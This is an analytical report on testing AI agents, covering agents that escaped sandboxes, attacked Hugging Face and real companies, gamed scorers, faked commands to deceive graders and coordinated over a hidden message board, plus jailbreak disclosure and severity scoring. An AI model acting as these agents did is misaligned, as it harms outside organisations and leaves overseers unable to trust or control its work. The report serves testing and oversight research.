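The customer has to define these rules, but it doesn't have to pay an outsider to test them. It can write its own tests with free software, as ASAPP's program suggests, or use the ones that come with a lab's platform. It has more reason to hire an outside company when it uses models from several labs and wants to test them all the same way, or when it doesn't want the seller of an agent to be the only one checking it. The second concern will be reasonable for businesses that use OpenAI's tests on OpenAI's agents.

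## Whether jailbreak testing would catch misbehaviour that no attacker asked for

In 2026, several AI agents broke rules without anyone pushing them to. Critics of jailbreak testing say this kind of failure matters most, and ordinary jailbreak tests would have missed nearly all of this misbehaviour. But two of the weaknesses behind the incidents resemble ones that jailbreakers already exploit, and some of the testing companies' methods could help find the others.

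### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve secret data. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It relied on sandboxes, sealed environments that were supposed to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out through a shared service that supplied them with software. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

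Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were meant to use couldn't produce the flag. They looked for a general way to fool the automated scorer, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

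The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, so they didn't simply submit the flags.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. METR also admits that concern about discouraging labs from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

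A jailbreak test would almost certainly not have warned OpenAI, because hacking was the assigned task and the agents had nothing to refuse. They went wrong when the permitted methods failed and they used forbidden ones. METR found that they joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their task.

OpenAI traced part of the problem to training. Its technical report on the incident describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but found a way to reach the original and copied it. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time. The website had no control for setting one, so the agent took over the underlying system and changed the time there. Training rewarded both agents, which made similar behavior more likely, and this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research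 model. Testing whether the finished model would give out bomb recipes would not have revealed any of this.

In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to take part. A test for this failure would therefore need very hard tasks, long runs and some way to cheat, but no jailbreak.

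One part of the incident does resemble a jailbreak. Most of the agents hadn't thought of the message board themselves. They found messages from unknown agents and then departed from their tasks, much as an agent does when it obeys instructions hidden on a web page. OpenAI now plans to train and test agents to resist manipulation through unverified channels. Companies that run contests on indirect prompt injection already know how to build such tests.

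The comparison is limited, though, because the messages offered the agents help with something they were already trying to do, which is more like recruitment than hijacking. The agent that started the main board had an impossible task and no board to read, so an injection test couldn't have predicted what it would do.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring for an agent working alone but less so for large groups, because a hundredfold reduction in 700 attackers would still leave seven, and a single agent started the main board.

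### When the simulation was real

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, a Claude model broke into a real organization's systems. All six runs used environments supplied by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for several labs. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

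In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the system was real but carried on. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Early on, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar showed 2026. In a third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped on its own once it realized that the company was real.

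Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had given the models false information and saw no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own. On this view, the models resemble the deceived pharmacy assistant in the earlier example. This is a reasonable defense of Mythos 5, although Anthropic admits that the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behavior. The argument is weak for Opus 4.7, which had noticed the truth. In two of its runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, but this looks more like an excuse than a mistake.

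Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better to signs that a target is real, but warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

Ordinary jailbreak tests would have missed this problem too, since the models had permission to attack. But Mythos 5 convinced itself that nothing around it was real. Telling a model the same thing is a familiar jailbreaking trick, which Fredrikson says still works on some leading models. A model that drops its caution whenever it thinks it is in a simulation is vulnerable both to attackers who lie and to testers who make an honest mistake. So a jailbreak tester could have learned something relevant by measuring how easily a model accepts that its surroundings are fake.

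The tester would still have needed luck or a lot of runs to see the rest. Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 1,000 runs would have only a 4% chance of including one. The rate was probably much higher in the scenario with the clashing name, but nobody knew to concentrate on that scenario.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a more encouraging case because tests caught the problem before release. OpenAI shelved the model in September, before its planned October launch. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to exceed what users had authorized without checking with them.

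Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another way, as it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The Hugging Face attack involved the same tension, since persistence made the agents useful but also kept them looking for ways to cheat.

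Suppose a manager asks an agent to book a train ticket. The agent can't get into the manager's account, so it uses a password it found in a colleague's notes, books the ticket and reports that everything went normally. Jailbreak testers have no reason to include this case, because the request and the ticket are harmless and nobody is trying to get anything forbidden. To spot the failure, a tester would have to know what the manager had authorized and compare it with the agent's actions and report.

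Testing companies come closest to catching misbehaviour that no attacker asked for when they test a customer's finished application, because they have to find out which actions the customer would count as failures. That experience may be more useful for detecting overreach than a large collection of jailbreaks.

### Separate tests for safeguards and alignment

OpenAI tests separately for jailbreaks and for misbehaviour that no attacker asked for. According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the version it released in September, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and attacked the model with its newest internal automated red teamers. Its alignment results come from different tests, which include a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, according to OpenAI's safety overview. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol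 at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope.

Outside groups have divided the testing of OpenAI's models in a similar way, with the UK AI Security Institute attacking safeguards and Apollo and METR looking for deception. Neither Apollo nor METR is mainly a jailbreak tester. A lab that wants outside help with alignment can therefore go to specialists, and a good record of finding jailbreaks doesn't by itself qualify a company to provide it.

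Still, alignment testers need to repeat their tests on new models, just as labs rerun old jailbreaks, because a later version can lose a protection that an earlier one had. The same can evidently happen with honesty and staying within scope, since GPT-6.1 regressed soon after GPT-6's good results.

### Tests that broke into real companies

Irregular's mistake affected Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. In May, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, one by guessing a password and two with login details it found in public repositories, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google said it didn't regard the incidents as misalignment, because the model stopped each time after identifying the systems as real. Google also hadn't thought the incidents needed public disclosure, because they did the companies no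 harm.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's model broke into a real outside service. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models attacked a website with the same name as the fictional target, then found and used login details for that site.

Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had checked the fictional name but missed a little-known website that used it. The models' instructions gave addresses inside the simulated network, and nearly all runs stayed there. The break-ins happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular typically has two or three days to run thousands of simulations, which leaves little time to read them.

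Irregular says that the labs' disclosures all describe the same underlying issue and aren't materially separate incidents. Constantin largely accepts this and thinks we can learn more from the cases about how labs manage their suppliers than about what the models can do. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagrees, telling The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

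Woodward has the better argument. Irregular says the issue came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different ones. One cause can also lead to different behavior. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it recognized a real target, while Gemini, by Google's account, stopped. The accident therefore provided some unplanned information about the models' alignment. The comparison between models isn't fair, though, because there were only a handful of runs and each lab described its own model.

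Irregular also learned of the fault in its own test environment from a client, which is awkward for a testing company. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and Google's in May, but nobody noticed until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in late July. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Google didn't disclose its case until September, about seven weeks after Anthropic did.

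Agents have also overreached in a test that deliberately gave them internet access. In July, the UK AI Security Institute let agents go online to download tools, as a real attacker would. OpenAI says the Institute identified 19 events in which models exceeded the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which in one case reused a login token that another lab's agent had left publicly accessible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in the Institute's testing.

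The instructions for that test named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they couldn't, but didn't specify what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet. The Institute noticed the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour. The vague instructions are a partial excuse, but a human security tester would probably have asked before using a stranger's login token.

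A chatbot that fails a jailbreak test usually produces only text, which the tester can keep private, but an agent with its safeguards off can harm people who never agreed to take part. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked the behavior in its three incidents, so the testers had removed protection that they needed because of their own mistake. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. This is much safer, but by Irregular's own argument it makes some tests less realistic, since real attackers use the internet.

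### Building situations that tempt a model

Companies that test agents already build pretend inboxes, shops and websites. To look for misbehaviour that nobody asked for, they could reuse these environments without an attacker. They might give the agent a task it can't complete honestly, leave a password where the agent will find it, and see what it does and what it reports afterwards.

A tester could check such a method on a model with a known fault. Transformer describes research on "model organisms", in which scientists try to produce misalignment in simple settings where they can measure success and failure. If a test misses a fault that researchers planted, its failure to find one in a new model is only weak evidence that the model has none.

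Deciding what counts as a failure is harder for misbehaviour that no attacker asked for than for jailbreaks. Suppose a tester builds a fake hospital and includes signs that it is real. A model that attacks it because it thinks the hospital is fake is right about that, and marking it down would penalize good judgement. But a tester who excused every such attack would also have excused Mythos 5, which reasoned similarly and happened to be wrong.

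One option is to make the test very hard to distinguish from ordinary work. OpenAI's use of internal Codex tasks should help, because a simulation based on real jobs contains fewer signs of staging than an invented one. Another option is to judge a model by what it does after it concludes that a target is real. A model that carries on at that point does not have the excuse of believing, rightly or wrongly, that it is in a simulation.

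### Searching for rare failures

Automated attackers could be adapted more easily to find misbehaviour that no attacker asked for. A program that rewords forbidden requests could instead keep the request innocent and change the circumstances, such as the difficulty of the task, the time available or the tools the model can use.

Searching for the conditions that bring out bad behavior could save a great deal of testing. Suppose an agent breaks into another system in one of every 10,000 ordinary runs. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. If impossible tasks made a break-in 47 times as likely, the same ratio as on the OpenAI agents' message board, the tester would need only about 640 runs. The ratio could be very different in another setting.

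Finding a jailbreak once is often enough to make it dangerous, because attackers can repeat it whenever they like, but a failure that nobody asked for is only as common as the circumstances that cause it. If a search shows that an agent lies when it has 11 broken tools and a contradictory deadline, the developer also needs to know how often customers put it in that position. Jailbreak testers normally deliver a list of the worst cases, which doesn't show how often those cases arise in use.

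Labs may do much of this searching themselves. OpenAI says it will use alignment audits to look for new kinds of failure and is working towards continuous automated red teaming of its research systems.

### Reading the transcripts

Grading is the least developed part of this work. A judge may have to read hundreds of steps, any of which could matter, instead of checking one answer for forbidden content. In a hacking test, nearly all the steps look suspicious. Irregular says existing monitoring tools flag most of the actions that models are supposed to take.

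If an automated grader had caught all six bad runs in Anthropic's review but wrongly flagged just 1% of the others, Anthropic's staff would have had about 1,410 false alarms to check. A second, more cautious grader could reduce that number, but it might also miss some of the six.

METR had to examine about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". Its automated classifier was particularly bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. A testing company offering the same service would have to charge for that access or persuade the lab to provide it for free.

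The agents also tried to deceive their graders. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents made it look as though they had run a different command from the one they ran, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both accounts can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR examined, or if OpenAI and METR were counting different things.

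The skills of a jailbreak-testing company apply most directly here. The agents were attacking an automated grader much as a jailbreaker attacks a chatbot, which supports the earlier argument that AI overseers need to withstand attack. Before relying on a grader to catch sabotage, a lab could hire a company to spend a month trying to fool it. The company would need to understand how a model could hide its misbehaviour, but not why it might misbehave.

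Detecting misbehaviour helps only if people act on the warning. On June 27, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the software service as a message board. The people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI reached this conclusion after the break-in, when it knew what to look for.

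Finding the cause of such an incident takes more access than finding a jailbreak. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. A jailbreak tester can do much of its work through the same interface as any other customer, but OpenAI could explain its agents' behavior only by going back through their training records.

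## How a jailbreak finding turns into a fix

A jailbreak finding makes people safer only once someone who can repair the system hears about it, judges how serious it is and changes something. In June 2026 a dispute over one finding took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks, largely because nobody had agreed beforehand how to report, assess and fix jailbreaks.

### Fable 5, from launch to return

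Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers meant to block hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless.

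Outside testers at the UK AI Security Institute had already developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own model card for this.

Soon after Claude Fable 5 launched, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have beaten its safeguards on sensitive cyber and chemistry topics, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic denied he had bypassed the safety classifiers. But the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".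 The public evidence doesn't settle who was right.

The most important finding came from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns about the models with senior officials that week, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*.

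On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script to time the cutoff, and Fable 5 stopped answering him at 9:59 that evening, Eastern time.

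Anthropic then worked with the government and Amazon on a fix and trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

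### What Amazon's researchers had shown

Both sides accept that the researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards were supposed to block. They disagree about whether that would have helped an attacker.

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which it considers less capable, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked out of caution.

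Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first program to reward people for reporting bugs, read the report at Anthropic's request and says she wasn't paid. According to her account from The Atlantic, which Willison quotes, the model refused a request about deliberately insecure code but accepted it when it was reworded to ask for a repair. She called this "the model working as intended" for defense.

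This is fairly good evidence that the finding was minor, but Anthropic ran the tests and chose the outside reader. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The researchers were judging the safeguards as a whole, so we can't infer from this how dangerous Amazon's technique was.

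Some other claims from that month are supported by much less evidence. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China of using the same jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said nobody in the White House had raised this with the company.

0DIN, a company that tests models for jailbreaks, blamed the order on Pliny's posts, which conflicts with Anthropic's account. It also claimed it had 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 when the suspension cut its testing short, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. A company that offers a jailbreak scanner has little reason to exaggerate how much harder models are to jailbreak, so the downward trend is more believable than its claim about Pliny's posts. But 0DIN tested the models against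 a catalog of known attacks, and labs may have trained their newer models on many of them.

The fix is a little odd because when the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and in Anthropic's tests Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If the finding was as minor as Anthropic says, the fix probably did little to hinder attackers, while ordinary programmers got more refusals.

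### Whether the order was proportionate

The government had some reason to act quickly. A source the administration called a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a hole in a model whose less restricted version was extraordinarily good at hacking. Officials couldn't be sure within a day that the hole was small. Unlike a successful attack on a hospital, switching off the model could be undone.

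Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official also blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem. Officials said they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to press accounts that Financial Express summarizes. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company had suddenly received a 90-minute deadline, with no earlier warning of a threat to national security. Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

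The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports Anthropic's objection that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't be cause for recalling a commercial model. If it were, hardly any model could stay on sale, since the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it had tried by late 2025.

The order was also poorly matched to the danger. Under it, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters the order was "not well thought-out". The Straits Times reported that it puzzled even some experts who favor export controls on advanced AI, because it affected allies as well as adversaries.

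The government could easily have defended a pause of a day or two while experts reproduced the finding. Its actual order looks disproportionate, mainly because models already on sale could do the same things and the government did not restrict them. Testing Amazon's requests on those models is quick, and Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had found the same level of capability in GPT-5.5. But the government had reason not to rely on the word of the company it was about to restrict, and no neutral body was responsible for checking.

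CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to take on that job. They would receive new jailbreaks, reproduce them and their variants, test them on models from across the industry, and choose a response based on severity. The mildest response would be a patch, and cutting off public access would be among the strongest. But a researcher who wants a flaw fixed might hesitate to report it to a government that has already taken a whole product offline because of one.

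### Why jailbreaks are harder to report than software bugs

Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser usually has an established way to report it. They tell the browser's maker, keep the flaw private for an agreed period while the company prepares a fix, and then publish their findings. If the flaw affects several companies' products, CERT/CC, a coordination center that has done this work since 1988, can contact them all.

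People who find jailbreaks lack a dependable way to report them, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), an article in AI Frontiers. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks himself. They say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run reward programs for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but researchers must first apply, be accepted and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

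Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability-reporting programs they have. A user who jailbreaks a Google model can press a thumbs-down button or fill in a legal complaint, but neither has room to explain the method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

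Reporting a jailbreak can also be legally risky, because to find one, a researcher has to ask for forbidden material, which breaks the developer's terms of use. Many companies promise not to take legal action against people who report ordinary security flaws in good faith, but that promise may not cover jailbreaks. Labs also worry that a written record showing they knew about a danger could later help someone sue them for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this gives labs a perverse incentive to leave reports unanswered.

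A programmer can often fix a software bug by tracing it to particular lines of code, but no line of code makes a model obey a strange request. The quickest repair is therefore to train a classifier to recognize the wording in the jailbreak report, but a slightly different wording may still work. In a footnote to its post on Fable 5, Anthropic says that software flaws are generally more straightforward to find and patch than jailbreaks.

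Google has given a similar reason for not running a disclosure program, saying that repairs take "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Even if Google is right, a lab that needs a long time to fix a flaw should want to hear about it early.

Finally, a jailbreak that works on one lab's model may work on its rivals' too. A researcher who tells only one lab leaves the others exposed, and a nondisclosure agreement can make it unclear whether the researcher may tell them. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* builds this transfer into a score out of ten:

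score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*S* + 0.3*F*)

Here *V* is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak beats, *M* is the share of tested models it beats, *S* is the share of forbidden subjects it works on, and *F* is the average fidelity of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that beats three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. If it worked on only one of the ten models, it would score 5.05. The formula doesn't measure whether an attacker gains something that isn't freely available elsewhere, which was the main question about Fable 5.

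### Reforms that labs could make now

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose four changes that individual labs could make immediately:

- Nondisclosure agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set waiting period. Researchers should also be free to warn governments and other affected labs.
- Labs should publish the standard by which they grade a jailbreak's severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
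- Reporting programs should run all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two with a narrow target.
- Labs should routinely share jailbreak data and repairs with each other. The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement that allows this among its members.

A longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC. It would take in reports, grade them by one standard, and notify every affected lab and the relevant parts of government at the same time. After a limited time for repairs, it would help the finder publish and would pay them a reward funded by the labs. It would also publish how long each lab takes to fix its models. FLARE-AI, a free tool that researchers from several American universities released in July 2026, is a first step. It sends reports into CERT/CC's process, although labs can choose whether to respond.

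Publishing repair times seems particularly useful, because a slow lab would have to explain itself to customers. A serious weakness is that the clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many labs' models before anyone had fixed them, which would make it a very attractive target for thieves. CERT/CC has faced a similar risk for decades, but the worst jailbreaks could help someone build a weapon.

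The Fable 5 affair has already led to one improvement. Anthropic opened a program through which anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of that model without signing a nondisclosure agreement. Participants can tell other affected companies about their findings and can publish them once they have agreed on timing with Anthropic. The program pays nothing, and Anthropic's program for weapons-related jailbreaks remains closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference between the two programs reflects outside pressure on Anthropic more than it reflects the size of the risks.

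### Scoring a jailbreak

When Anthropic and the government argued about Amazon's finding, they had no shared scale for rating it. Anthropic published a draft scale in early July, and in November the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is very similar. The Forum's version covers only cyber jailbreaks. It is open for comment until December 21, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

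The framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four components, according to Tom's Hardware. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical.

Capability gain is the most important component. A jailbreak gets 0 for it if the attacker could do the same thing with existing tools or models, and 3 if the jailbroken model is about as capable as it would be without safeguards. For deployment, a jailbreak gets 0 if an expert has to steer it throughout, and 3 if a novice can launch an automated attack with little effort. For discovery, it gets 0 if finding it takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

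Suppose a researcher with a large computing budget finds a jailbreak that gets a model to break into one brand of electronic door lock. The jailbroken model does this as well as it would without safeguards, but the jailbreak can't be adapted to anything else, and only an expert can use it. A month later, somebody posts it online. A year after that, a free tool can open the same locks.

| Component | When the researcher reports it | After someone posts it online | After the free tool appears |
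|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Simple total | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The jailbreak has the same total at the start, when it is powerful and secret, as at the end, when it is public but pointless. The Forum deals with this by using capability gain to set both a minimum and a maximum for the rest of the rating. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools therefore can't rate highly just because it is easy to find. The Forum stresses that a flaw that scores zero is not necessarily harmless, and that a lab should handle it through its ordinary policies.

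By this standard Amazon's finding would get little or no credit for capability gain, provided Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. In Anthropic's own draft, a zero for capability gain ends the scoring, and the finding is classed as "informational". That seems reasonable, but someone other than Anthropic should apply the scale, since it could dismiss the finding that has recently embarrassed the company most. CNAS proposes four similar criteria for the government to use. Unlike the Forum's, they include a separate measure of whether a jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or an agent's extended task, as it would have to in a real cyberattack.

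Measuring jailbreaks against existing tools also creates a problem. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that security across the industry depends greatly on the weakest frontier models people can access. If one careless lab sells a capable model that will help with hacking, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a careful lab's model adds nothing, so its score falls. Each lab could then point to the others as a reason not to hurry. The scale correctly measures how much one more jailbreak adds to the danger, but not how secure models ought to be.

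FAR.AI published version 1.0 of its Minimal Standard for Safeguards in July, alongside its leaderboard. The standard sets out attacks that any frontier model should withstand, all of them public techniques that other developers already defend against. So a lab that fails can't claim the attack was new or that no defense existed. The standard is deliberately modest. Like the leaderboard, it leaves out adaptive attacks, and FAR.AI says meeting it doesn't make a model secure.

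Because the techniques are public, a lab could also pass the test by training its classifiers on those techniques alone, which might leave them weak against others. A lab's fix for a jailbreak reported by a testing company can be just as narrow.

### Testing a repair with jailbreaks the lab hasn't seen

A patch stops only the reported input, while a fix stops every input that works for the same reason. If someone gets a weapon recipe by asking in Zulu, a lab could patch the problem by blocking that Zulu sentence, or fix it by making the model refuse such requests in every language. If the lab replays the tester's old transcripts and they no longer work, it can't tell whether it has patched the problem or fixed it.

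Machine-learning researchers normally check whether a model has learned a rule or memorized examples by testing it on examples kept out of its training. A testing company could do the same by withholding some of its findings from the lab and trying them on the model after the fix.

Suppose a company has 60 working jailbreaks in six families of ten. One family uses translation, another uses role play, and so on. The company gives the lab eight jailbreaks from each of the first five families. It keeps the other two from each, along with the whole sixth family. After the repair it tries all 60 again. The results might look like one of these rows:

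| What the lab did | Reported jailbreaks that still work | Withheld jailbreaks from reported families that still work | Jailbreaks from the withheld family that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched the reported inputs | 0 of 40 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fixed the reported families | 0 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Made the system more robust in general | 0 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

A lab that checked only the reported jailbreaks would get a perfect score in all three cases. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for the Fable 5 repair is this kind of result because it covers the specific technique in Amazon's report. It is good evidence that the repair worked on that technique, but it doesn't show how the new classifier handles related ones.

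A real test would need larger numbers. By the same statistics as for FAR.AI's random attacks, if all ten jailbreaks in a test failed, up to about 26% of similar ones could still work, while 100 failures out of 100 would lower that limit to about 3%. Models also don't give the same answer every time, so the tester should run each jailbreak repeatedly before and after the repair. Running the jailbreaks on the old and new versions at the same time would help rule out other causes for the failures, such as a change in account monitoring.

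A lab could make a fix look effective, perhaps without meaning to, by having its classifier refuse nearly everything about computer security, so the tester also has to try a large set of harmless requests. Anthropic's fix made Fable 5 refuse more of these, so some of the fix's success may have come from extra caution rather than from recognizing attacks better.

Withholding a dangerous jailbreak leaves the public exposed to it, which is a good reason not to withhold the worst findings. The tester could hold back the rest for only a few days, or leave them with a government institute or clearinghouse that could release them in an emergency. The tester could also report everything, write new variants after the repair, and try them on both versions, using the old one to check that the variants would have worked before the repair.

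The lab would have to agree to the test in its contract, because clients normally receive every finding. The lab would also see the withheld prompts in its logs as soon as the tester used them, so each set is good for only one honest test. Testing companies would therefore steadily need new attacks. They would also have to tell paying clients that their repairs had failed, which is a good reason to have someone other than the client choose the withheld set.

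If the tester can also run the test with the classifiers switched off, the results are evidence about the model's alignment. A model that refuses a family of jailbreaks withheld from its training has probably learned something closer to the rule its developer intended.
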